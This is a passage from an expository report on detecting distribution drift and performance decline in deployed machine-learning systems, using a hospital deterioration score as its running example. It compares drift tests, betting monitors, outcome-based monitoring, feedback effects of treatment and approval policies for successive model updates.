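The hospital can therefore detect a fairly small shift with very few false alarms if it waits for enough patients. A large shift takes fewer patients to detect. If a laboratory's change of units moved an input by a full standard deviation, one day's patients would be enough to detect it more than 99% of the time, even under the strictest threshold. It would make sense to run a daily check for large shifts and a slower one for small shifts.

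These figures apply when patients are independent and the test targets the right kind of change. PSI responds to any change in a distribution's shape, which makes it less sensitive to a change in the average. In simulations by Karasan and Hekimoğlu, it detected a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation 32% of the time with 200 cases in each group and 96% of the time with 1,000.

### False alarms over 30 days without drift

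*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of false alarms. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public set of income records with 14 inputs, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. PSI used ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm across five repetitions.

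| Detector | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

PSI would have been useless at the hospital's daily batch size. Singh concludes that it becomes suitable above about 200 cases, but that number may not apply elsewhere. For 14 independent inputs and batches of 100, the chi-squared formula predicts alarms on about seven days out of 30, far fewer than 29. The difference may arise because the income records contain categories as well as quantities, and rare categories leave bins almost empty. The batch size needed may therefore be larger for data sets with more rare categories.

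The results on the Bonferroni correction are unreliable. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it for every batch size from 50 to 500. Singh also gives the corrected threshold for 14 inputs as about 0.007, when 0.05 ÷ 14 is 0.0036. If the inputs were independent, 14 uncorrected KS tests should have raised false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days, so a count of 0.2 suggests that both versions used a corrected threshold. MMD tests all the inputs together and needs no correction for their number. These problems do not affect the PSI results, which used a fixed alarm level.

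Singh then raised people's ages by 5 to 20 years, phasing in the change over ten days, apparently in batches of 200 cases. For the 5-year shift, KS signalled on 30% of the drift days and took about a week to raise its first alarm. For the 20-year shift, it signalled on 90% of them, starting after two days. PSI did about as well. MMD had raised almost no false alarms, but it also never signalled this drift, even at 20 years, probably because its default similarity function gave little weight to a change in one input out of 14.

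### Tests that stay valid however often staff look

The Bonferroni correction requires a known number of tests, but a hospital may use its score for years. Some tests for this situation treat monitoring as a series of bets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, no bet is favourable, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20, and staff can check it every minute without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

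In the hospital, the monitor could bet on each new patient's blood pressure. Let p be the share of reference patients with a reading at or below the new one. With no shift, p averages about ½. Each patient multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε)

Here η, between −1 and 1, is the size and direction of the bet, ε is a charge on every bet because the reference data are only a sample, and κ is a scaling factor that stops the money from becoming negative. With 10,000 reference patients, ε is about 0.014 and κ about 1.95. If the gambler bets half the maximum on higher readings, a patient at the 90th percentile increases the money by 38% and one at the 20th reduces it by 31%. After a real rise in blood pressure, the money grows.

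The size of the reference set matters because the charge depends on it. With only 200 reference patients, ε is nearly 0.10, so the bets gain only if the average percentile moves by almost ten points. There is also a small chance that an unrepresentative reference sample makes the charge too low. If the designer allows 5% for that risk too, the overall limit on false alarms rises from 5% to 9.75%.

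Shifts seldom begin on the first day of monitoring, which makes betting tests slower to detect them. The gambler loses money to the charge during a long period of normal data and has to win it back after the shift. For an earlier test of this kind, Liu and colleagues found that the median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases, or 80 days at the hospital. Their new test divides the starting money among many gamblers who begin on different dates, so a gambler who begins just after the shift has no losses to win back. On synthetic data and artificially corrupted images, it detected shifts two to five times faster when they came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases.

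Some delay in detecting a shift is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that if a monitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if the designer knows exactly what the shift will look like. After one year at the hospital, an alarm requires about four times as much evidence as on the first day, but because logarithms grow slowly, a second year adds only about 5% more.

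Older methods usually control the average time until a false alarm instead. Such a monitor will eventually raise a false alarm, but it can react faster. For the hospital, an average of one false alarm a year may be the more sensible limit, because staff can investigate it and restart the monitor. A rule that requires only a "low false alarm rate" would not specify which of the two limits applies.

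The reference data must also stay fixed. Some earlier betting tests compare each new case with every case seen so far. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that cases arriving after a shift then join the comparison group and make later cases look normal. The paper's test uses fixed reference data and computes the exact distribution of each new rank from the earlier ranks.

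A fair comparison of detectors must hold the false-alarm rate constant. *What Changed?* (2026) does this by tuning each detector to raise no false alarms on data without drift, but two detectors that track a model's errors raised them at every setting. A third avoided false alarms only at a threshold that made it miss every drift in one set of test streams. A betting test raised no false alarms and took about 20% longer to detect drift, a delay that would be acceptable to most hospitals.

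### When consecutive cases resemble each other

A betting test's guarantee usually requires the cases to be exchangeable, as in conformal prediction. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, examined what happens when they are not. They attached a betting monitor to software that continually corrects the forecasts of three frozen models, and ran it on five sets of real data, including weather, traffic and electricity. All 135 runs raised an alarm, whereas at most about seven would have been expected to if the 5% limit had held. On artificial data with independent cases, the same monitor raised an alarm in at most one run out of 60.

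Real weather and traffic change, so some of those alarms may have been correct. But Han and Qu also ran the complete system on artificial data with no drift, and it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The monitor tracked forecast errors from a system that kept adjusting itself, and successive errors were related. The set-up made this worse than it might be elsewhere, because each 96-step outcome shared 95 steps with the next. Even so, the result is a serious warning for adaptive systems, whose own updates can break the assumption the monitor relies on.

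The alarms also did damage, because each one triggered an automatic change in how the software adapted. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept this response active, and one model's error peaked at 12 times the level without the monitor. If software acts on alarms without human review, a false alarm can do far more harm than wasting an hour of an engineer's time.

Related cases are also a problem at the hospital, partly because a patient who stays for five days appears in five daily batches. Counting each admission once would help. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims a false alarm limit should also report how often the installed monitor raises an alarm on clean data. The hospital could do this by running the monitor on records from a past year in which staff found no change.

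### Images and other high-dimensional data

Fourteen inputs are few compared with the thousands of pixels in a medical image. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of detection methods for such data. The researchers applied artificial shifts, such as noise, rotation and missing categories, to two standard collections of small images and counted how often each method detected them at the 5% significance level.

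| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the outputs of an image classifier | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell new from old | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method reused the outputs of a model trained to recognise the images, so a firm can apply it to a classifier it already has. The hospital could likewise test the risks its score displays, which requires one test instead of 14. That test would miss any shift that changed the patients but left the overall distribution of risks the same.

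The size of the shift mattered more than the choice of method. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and using 10,000 images raised the figure for small shifts only to 54%. The tests also detected a shift between the official training and test images of one collection, where the handwritten sixes slant slightly differently. Rabanser and colleagues judged this difference harmless, and the split was meant to be random. The alarm was statistically correct but had no practical use, which is another reason to state how large a shift is tolerable. Determining whether a larger shift harms anyone usually requires data on outcomes.

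In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on a new collection. In windows of only 16 images, one test consistently detected the shift, while another seldom did and needed larger windows. The same detector could also behave differently with another classifier or another shift. These detection rates count only shifted windows, so a detector that signalled all the time would score 100%.

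Almansour and Tonguz also tried methods that judge each image separately. These took between 0.1 and 4 milliseconds, but catching 95% of the shifted images meant also flagging 83% to 88% of the ordinary ones. Grouping images avoids many such errors but adds the time needed to collect the images. Computing time also matters for a drone, but it is negligible for the hospital, where a batch of 200 patients takes four days to arrive.

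Most of this evidence comes from simulations and prepared data sets. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, Naveed and colleagues found only nine that evaluated it in live use and 45 with no formal evaluation. A provider therefore can't rely on published false alarm rates to predict the rate at a particular hospital.

### What a rule has to specify

If a rule requires only that hospitals "monitor for drift", a hospital could comply with a monitor that raises an alarm every day or one that never does. For input tests, the rule or the provider's plan would have to specify at least the following.

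| Point to settle | Example for the hospital score |
|---|---|
| What to compare | The average of each of the 14 inputs, with a fixed treatment of missing values |
| Reference data | The same 10,000 patients throughout, each admission counted once |
| Smallest shift to detect | A quarter of a standard deviation in any input |
| Batches and timing | One day's patients for large shifts, ten days' patients for small ones |
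| Detection target | 99% for a full-deviation shift after one day; 90% for a quarter-deviation shift within 20 days |
| False alarm limit | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year, across all inputs and both schedules |
| Evidence | Number of alarms when the monitor runs on a past year with no known change |

If the rule used the population stability index (PSI), it would also have to specify the bins and how to treat empty ones. If it used a betting test, it would have to specify whether the false-alarm limit applies to the monitor's whole lifetime or to the average time until a false alarm.

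The numbers depend on one another, so a regulator cannot choose each of them freely. With 50 patients a day, the targets in the table are achievable if the patients are close to independent. Under the same false alarm limit, the chance of detecting the quarter-deviation shift after one day would be below 1%. The regulator could require the provider to show this calculation in its plan, using the number of patients each customer actually has. A clinic with five patients a day would need 100 days to collect the 500 cases that the hospital collects in ten, so a single deadline would be too slow for the hospital or impossible for the clinic.

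## Whether a detected shift shows that the system does harm

Suppose the ten-day check correctly detects that the hospital's patients are older than those in the reference data. Staff still don't know whether the score now misses more of the patients who deteriorate. Suspending it would deprive nurses of a useful warning if it works as well as before, but if it has got worse, every week of delay adds to the missed events.

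Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, and that this distinction matters more than the one between covariate and label shift. They call a shift harmful when it raises the model's average error, or another measure chosen in advance, by more than a set tolerance. Any other shift is benign, even if a test detects it easily.

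### Alarms without harm

A covariate shift can be harmless or harmful. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis score whose training data include many young adults. If more young adults arrive, the inputs change, but the predictions stay as good or improve, because young people's risk is lower and easier to predict. If the hospital starts treating people much older than anyone in the training data, the predictions may fail.

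People cannot reliably tell which shifts do harm by looking at the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a classifier on clean images of handwritten digits, then corrupted new images in several ways and tested them with an alarm meant to detect a ten-point rise in the error rate. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them did not consistently trigger the alarm. Moving the digit within the frame did, although a person could still read it easily.

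In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario. Their classifier checked each image for 14 findings. Their monitor compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, using both a compressed version of each image and the classifier's outputs. The monitor detected the first wave of COVID-19 after some delay, but the classifier's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a patient with a finding above one without it) stayed stable throughout.

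This is only moderate evidence that the shift was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC did not measure how the classifier handled the new disease. Software had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can also make such automatic labels less accurate. Averages also hid some changes. When the researchers simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

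Kore and colleagues still want hospitals to monitor inputs, partly because a shift can invalidate the performance figures. Suppose a hospital checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month, matching its patient mix, and finds that 8% of the men's alerts and 20% of the women's are false, or 9.2% overall. If the patient mix reverses but staff keep checking 90 men and 10 women, they will still measure 9.2%, although the true figure has risen to 18.8%.

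Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared alarms with measured harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur, and ran two public classifiers on them, which gave 60 combinations. An alarm based on the classifiers' internal representations, the numbers a network computes from an image before it makes its predictions, went off in 58 combinations (97%). An alarm based on their raw outputs went off in 52%. Yet in 22 combinations the predicted probabilities matched the true frequencies better than before the alteration, so at least 20 of the 58 representation alarms accompanied an improvement on that measure.

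Badea and colleagues also constructed changes that could do no harm. A classifier's last layer computes its outputs z from the representation h as

z = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed numbers. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, adding it to h leaves every output the same. The representation alarm detected all six changes of this kind, and the output alarm detected none. The representation alarms were statistically correct, but nothing had happened to the predictions.

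Output monitoring predicted some harms better than others. Forecasts based on the average movement in predicted probabilities had less than half the error of a simple baseline for changes in the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes. They were worse than the baseline for changes in AUROC. A provider therefore has to decide which harm it wants to detect before it can choose a suitable alarm.

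These alterations were artificial, and both classifiers missed the quality threshold that the researchers had set in advance. Two other classifiers met their own quality threshold and gave the same result for harmless changes, so poor classifier quality is unlikely to explain that result.

Staff also need to know what caused the alarm, because the same drift alarm can have causes that call for different responses. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Recorded page visits by younger users suddenly drop. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily changed the mix of users, the engineer can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed younger users' behaviour, the model needs retraining. If a change in the database has corrupted the records,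 someone has to repair them.

At the hospital, an input alarm is therefore a good reason to check the laboratory feed and examine recent outcomes, but a weak reason to suspend the score unless staff find a fault that makes the inputs wrong.

### Harm without an alarm

The opposite failure, harm without a detected shift, is worse for patients because nobody investigates. Suppose the hospital sees 3,000 patients in 60 days, and the score flags 85 of them. Now suppose a new infection makes some patients with normal readings deteriorate, while a new drug helps many of those with abnormal readings.

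| | Before the changes | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Patients flagged | 85 | 85 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 51 | 30 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 9 | 30 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 50% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who deteriorate) | 60% | 35% |

The patients arrive with the same readings in both cases, so P(X) is identical and only P(Y|X) differs. Any monitor of inputs is a rule that turns a set of readings into a decision to raise an alarm or stay silent. Because the readings follow the same distribution before and after,

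P(alarm | before) = P(alarm | after)

If the monitor has a false alarm rate of 5% at the unchanged hospital, it detects this collapse in sensitivity only 5% of the time. More patients or a better test would not help. Monitoring the displayed risks would not help either, because a frozen score computes them from the same readings. Even counting the patients who deteriorate would not reveal the change, because the total is 60 in both cases.

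Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. An analyst who knows the full joint distribution of old inputs and outcomes, and the full distribution of new inputs, can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new cases only if a further assumption narrows P(Y|X) to a single possibility.

Concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs, as it did during the pandemic, and an input monitor may then raise a useful alarm. But a regulator can't rely on the inputs changing whenever concept drift occurs.

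### Estimating accuracy before outcomes arrive

Several methods estimate current accuracy from inputs alone, and each relies on an assumption about the shift. Suppose the score flags 170 patients in the next 60 days instead of 85. The table gives three explanations, treating patients simply as flagged or unflagged.

| Explanation | What stays the same | Correct alerts | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
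| More patients arrive with worrying readings (covariate shift) | Risk for given readings | 102 | 60% | 92% |
| Deterioration becomes more common (label shift) | Readings typical of each outcome | 137 | 81% | 85% |
| A unit error makes healthy patients look ill | The patients and their outcomes | 51 | 30% | 85% |

The same doubling of alerts could mean that the score has become more useful or that most of its alerts are false. Detailed readings would sometimes show which is true, but Garg and colleagues construct a case in which covariate shift and label shift produce exactly the same inputs but different error rates.

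Under covariate shift, an analyst can reweight the old cases to resemble the new ones. Each old case with inputs x gets the weight p_new(x) ÷ p_old(x), and the weighted error estimates the current error. This works only if the old data include cases like the new ones. Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome instead, and the analyst has to estimate the new outcome rate from the model's predictions.

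Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, estimates a model's accuracy from its confidence. If the model was 90% accurate on the old cases, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceeded. If only 82% of new cases exceed that level, the method estimates 82% accuracy. In tests on image and text data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method still fails when a model is confidently wrong. In the example of the new infection, the model's confidence would not change, so neither would the estimate.

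Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of a wrong assumption. Their model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers really became less active. In another, a faulty database join recorded zero activity for half of them, and a third scenario combined both. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared each estimate with the true score.

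| What changed | Error if the analyst assumes no change | Error of reweighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Optimal transport matches new records to old ones, assuming that the outcomes stayed the same and only the recorded inputs changed. Each method did well where its assumption held. When both changes happened together, each did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Leest and colleagues therefore use records from the data pipeline, such as failed joins and stale tables, to identify which part of a shift comes from faulty data. This generally improved the estimates in experiments with simulated faults.

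A regulator can accept a label-free estimate as an early warning if the provider states the assumption behind it and later compares the estimate with real outcomes. The estimate would be poor evidence that the system complies with a performance limit.

### Monitoring the errors themselves

Once outcomes are available, a monitor can track errors directly and ignore harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test compares two bounds. Let U be an upper bound on the error rate before release and Lₜ a lower bound on the average error rate from release until time t. The monitor raises an alarm when

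Lₜ > U + ε

where ε is the tolerated increase. Lₜ is constructed to hold at all times at once, so staff can check as often as they like, as with the betting tests on inputs. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, whatever form the shift takes. Outcomes may arrive late or in batches. In one experiment with three strengths of artificial fog on photographs, only the heaviest fog consistently raised the alarm.

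However, an average taken since release is slow to reflect a late failure. Suppose the score misses 15% of events for a year and then starts missing 30%. With a tolerance of five points, an alarm is justified only once the average exceeds 20%. That takes another 183 events, or half a year, even if staff know every error rate exactly. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at each time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then applies to the average time until a false alarm.

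Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the current error rate exceeds a fixed limit. Their monitor is another betting test, and with a 5% limit on false alarms it again raises an alarm when the money has grown 20-fold. It needs the true outcome after each decision, and multiplies the money after each case by

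1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, ε is now the limit on the error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. For the hospital, let the limit be 20% of events missed and λ be 1. Each missed event multiplies the money by 1.8 and each caught event by 0.8. At a miss rate of exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the money isn't expected to grow. If the score misses 40% of events from the start, an alarm takes about 30 events. At 30%, it takes about 150.

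A constant bet would lose almost all the money during a year with few errors. Timans and colleagues avoid this by betting nothing while the estimated error rate is below the limit. They tested the method on satellite images from the five years after the classifier's training data ended. A simple running average of errors rejected some settings too early. The betting monitor stayed within its false alarm limit and was faster than the other monitors that stayed within theirs.

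Prinster and colleagues' system, WATCH, tries to identify the cause as well. One monitor tracks only the inputs. The other tracks how unusual each outcome is, given the model's prediction, and reweights the old cases to allow for mild covariate shift. The two monitors together suggest a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
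| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too severe for reweighting |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

The diagnosis can be wrong if concept drift and covariate shift happen together, since the input alarm would make the concept drift look like severe covariate shift. The outcome monitor also tests for errors becoming either larger or smaller, so a change that improves the predictions could trigger it.

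On three public data sets, WATCH detected harmful concept drift after about 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the same limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. When Prinster and colleagues controlled the average time to a false alarm instead, WATCH's advantage nearly disappeared on two of the data sets. Early versions of their paper omitted an assumption from a theorem. They have since corrected the theorem, and the assumption holds in the setting they tested.

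### How many outcomes a monitor needs

Monitoring errors is the most direct method, but it can be very slow. Suppose the hospital wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80%, using a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of success. The number of true events it needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 342

At one event a day, that is nearly a year and about 17,100 patients.

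| Sensitivity falls from 85% to | True events needed | Time at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 342 | 49 weeks |
| 75% | 91 | 13 weeks |
| 70% | 43 | 6 weeks |

The time needed to detect a change falls steeply as the change grows, because the required number of observations depends inversely on the square of the change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds a similar pattern in tests that staff can check continuously, where the expected delay shrinks as the rise in error grows.

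These figures also hold only if the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly. If the hospital estimated it from the 200 events in the reference data, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even with unlimited new events, the chance of detecting a five-point fall would be only about 63%. A provider that wants to promise reliable detection of small declines therefore needs a large reference set as well as enough time to collect new events.

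Outcomes may also take a long time to become known. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues give the examples of fraud, which a customer or bank may report weeks later, and loan default, which can take months. This delay adds to the time needed to collect enough cases, and it can also bias early results. A lender that counts only loans with a known outcome will see early defaults long before it can confirm that other customers have repaid in full.

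If labels are expensive, a second model can supply provisional ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines these with a few true labels. Suppose a classifier's error rate on 1,000 X-rays is 12% when measured against provisional labels. A radiologist then labels another 50, on which the error rate is 16% against the radiologist's labels and 13% against the provisional ones. The method adds the three-point difference to the 12% and estimates an error rate of 15%. Poor provisional labels make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

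The combined method gives a modest gain. In a test on images with one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without true labels never raised an alarm. For a language model answering questions, the combined method reduced the delay from about 250 steps to 220. It would help less with the hospital score, because the provider can eventually get nearly every outcome from the records. The difficulty there is that so few patients deteriorate.

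### When the score changes the outcomes

Even complete outcome records can be misleading, because a useful alert prompts treatment that changes the outcomes. Suppose the score flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent deterioration in 30 of those 60, measured precision falls from 60% to 30%, although the score and the patients are the same.

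Measured sensitivity falls too. A score with 85% sensitivity would miss 10 or 11 other patients who deteriorate. After treatment, the records contain 30 events among flagged patients and 10 or 11 among the rest, which gives a sensitivity of about 74%. If the limit on the decline were five points, the hospital would have to suspend the score, even though sensitivity fell because the alerts led to effective treatment. If doctors later started to ignore the alerts, both measures would recover while patients fared worse.

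Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, study this problem with a sepsis warning system that estimates a patient's risk under standard care alone. Monitoring only patients who received no extra treatment avoids outcomes altered by it, but these are mostly patients whom the system rated as low risk, and the group changes as doctors come to trust the system more or less. Monitoring overall accuracy in this group can therefore raise false alarms or take too long to detect a decline.

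Feng and colleagues propose comparing patients with the same displayed risk. Among untreated patients shown a 20% risk, for example, the monitor tracks how many deteriorate. They prove that this works under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same displayed risk and other recorded characteristics, the decision to treat carries no information about what would have happened without treatment.
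- Doctors do use unrecorded information, but the bias this causes stays constant over time.

Suppose that 20% of all patients given a 20% risk score would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat the sickest, so only 12% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If this eight-point gap stays constant, a rise from 12% to 17% among untreated patients means that the share of all these patients who would deteriorate without treatment has also risen by five points. If doctors start treating more patients with that score, the gap changes, and the monitor may register a change in treatment as a change in the score's accuracy.

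The method also runs out of data if doctors treat nearly everyone the score flags. Feng and colleagues add that providers of adaptive systems should use separate data to update and monitor the model, because using the same outcomes for both can bias the comparison.

The method was applied to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. A frozen version triggered an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. This is encouraging for retraining in this case, but a harmless side effect of treatment is easier to study than a death that treatment might have prevented.

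In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated six monitoring procedures, which combined three criteria with two sources of data, and found that some worked better than others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that monitoring based on causal reasoning requires that the model's effect on outcomes be identifiable. The hospital could identify this effect by withholding alerts from a few patients at random, but it would be denying them a warning that it believes is useful. Comparing wards that adopt the score on different dates would be easier to justify, although the wards might differ in other ways.

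Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act addresses one part of this problem, in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures. This would apply if the hospital score kept learning from treated patients and concluded that their original readings were safe. The provision on feedback loops does not mention frozen systems, but a frozen score's alerts distort the outcome records in the same way. Its provider would have to deal with that distortion in the monitoring plan under Article 72, which does not prescribe a method for doing so.

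## Whether many small permitted updates can add up to a worse system

A provider can test every update honestly, follow the rules and still end up with a much worse system. Suppose each update to the hospital score may lower sensitivity by at most one percentage point from the previous version. If every update loses the full point, ten updates lower sensitivity from 85% to 75% without breaking the rule. With quarterly retraining, this takes two and a half years, after which the score misses about 91 events a year instead of 55.

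*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes several ways ten losses in a row could happen, even though providers intend their updates to help. A manufacturer might drop some inputs to make its software cheaper or easier to interpret. It might repeatedly fit the software too closely to its training data, or train it on patients who don't resemble later ones.

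### The choice of comparison version

A rule can compare an update with the previous version, the original version, the best version approved so far or a fixed floor. The table shows how far sensitivity could eventually fall under each rule if the provider measures every version on the same patients.

| Rule for each update | If the score only declines from 85% | If it first improves to 91% |
|---|---|---|
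| At most 1 point below the previous version | No limit | No limit |
| At most 3 points below the original version | 82% | 82% |
| At least 80% | 80% | 80% |
| At most 3 points below the best approved version | 82% | 88% |

The previous version is the natural comparison for a single update, because patients would keep getting it if the provider did nothing. However, comparing each update only with the version before it doesn't limit the total loss over many updates. Comparing updates with the original version or the floor does limit that loss, but still allows them to undo all the improvements made since approval.

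A floor can also block a useful update when the patients change. Suppose the current version had a sensitivity of 85% on last year's patients but has only 80% on this year's, and a retrained version reaches 84% on this year's. A floor of 85% would keep the worse version in use. Burgon and colleagues call the five points that the current version lost on the new patients "potential" and the four points that retraining recovered "learning". The measured change is learning minus potential, or −1 point, even though the update helped. To separate these effects, the provider must keep old versions in working order and run them on new patients.

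### Bio-creep in simulated approvals

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". In a non-inferiority trial, a company shows that a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each trial uses the latest successful drug as its comparison, a series of successes can end with a drug much worse than the first.

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated six policies for approving updates to a medical classifier. Under four of them, an update had to pass a test: it could be no more than five points worse on either sensitivity or specificity, and it had to be better on at least one. The table gives averages over 50 runs of each simulation.

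| Policy | Test for an update | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, rises and falls | Average sensitivity, growing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | None | Omitted | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | Against the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | Against the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| BAC | Against all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
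| BABR | As BAC, but clear improvements add to the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Fixed | No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

In the steady decline, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures alternated. Each update looked acceptable, but every two consecutive updates lost 1.25 points on both measures. Under Reset, nearly nine updates passed on average, and sensitivity ended about seven points below the original. Baseline prevented most of the decline.

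The second simulation reversed this ranking. The proposed models improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of getting worse and ten of getting better. The original version was weak, so even a poor later model could beat it, and about 42 updates passed under Baseline. Feng, Emerson and Simon call an approval bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. In the worst stretch of 15 periods, Baseline averaged 6.3 bad approvals and Reset averaged 0.02. In the steady decline, the averages were 0.06 for Baseline and 1.18 for Reset.

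BAC (bad approval count) and BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios) had no bad approvals in either simulation. BAC tests each new version against every approved one, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. An error budget keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 periods to at most 0.2. Each test uses part of the budget, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the 15-period window. BABR also adds to the budget when an update proves better than the previous benchmark.

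This protection delays good updates. In the third simulation, the developer retrained on a growing set of data, and most updates helped. All the policies that allowed updates ended near 95% sensitivity, but BAC and BABR took longer to reach it, so patients had worse predictions in the meantime. The protection also isn't permanent, because a limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals in every 15 periods still allows an average of nearly three in 200 periods. Feng, Emerson and Simon acknowledge that a permanent guarantee would lose much of the benefit of updating, and suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years.

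These results are good evidence that sensible-looking rules can permit a serious decline, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the sequence of updates.

### What the guarantees assume about the data

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that the population and data source stay constant. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, considers this unlikely in practice, particularly over long periods.

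BAC may need only a weaker condition, that the same updates remain acceptable over time. In another simulation from 2019, it still controlled bad approvals when performance rose and fell, as long as this condition held. When the set of acceptable updates changed from period to period, an update could look better during testing and be worse afterwards. The model approved under BAC then ended with a sensitivity of 63%, whereas the original version would have had 77%. The gap averaged only about two percentage points over the whole simulation, but a hospital would have had good reason to stop updating.

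Feng proposes a method for data that change at a limited rate. The system may abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty, and software adjusts how readily it approves updates as outcomes arrive. If the hospital sets the penalty for abstaining equal to a 10% error rate and allows a further two points, the average penalty across errors and abstentions stays at or below 12%. However, the method requires knowing in advance how fast the data can change, and the system may stay within the limit by making fewer predictions.

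### Useless updates that pass by chance

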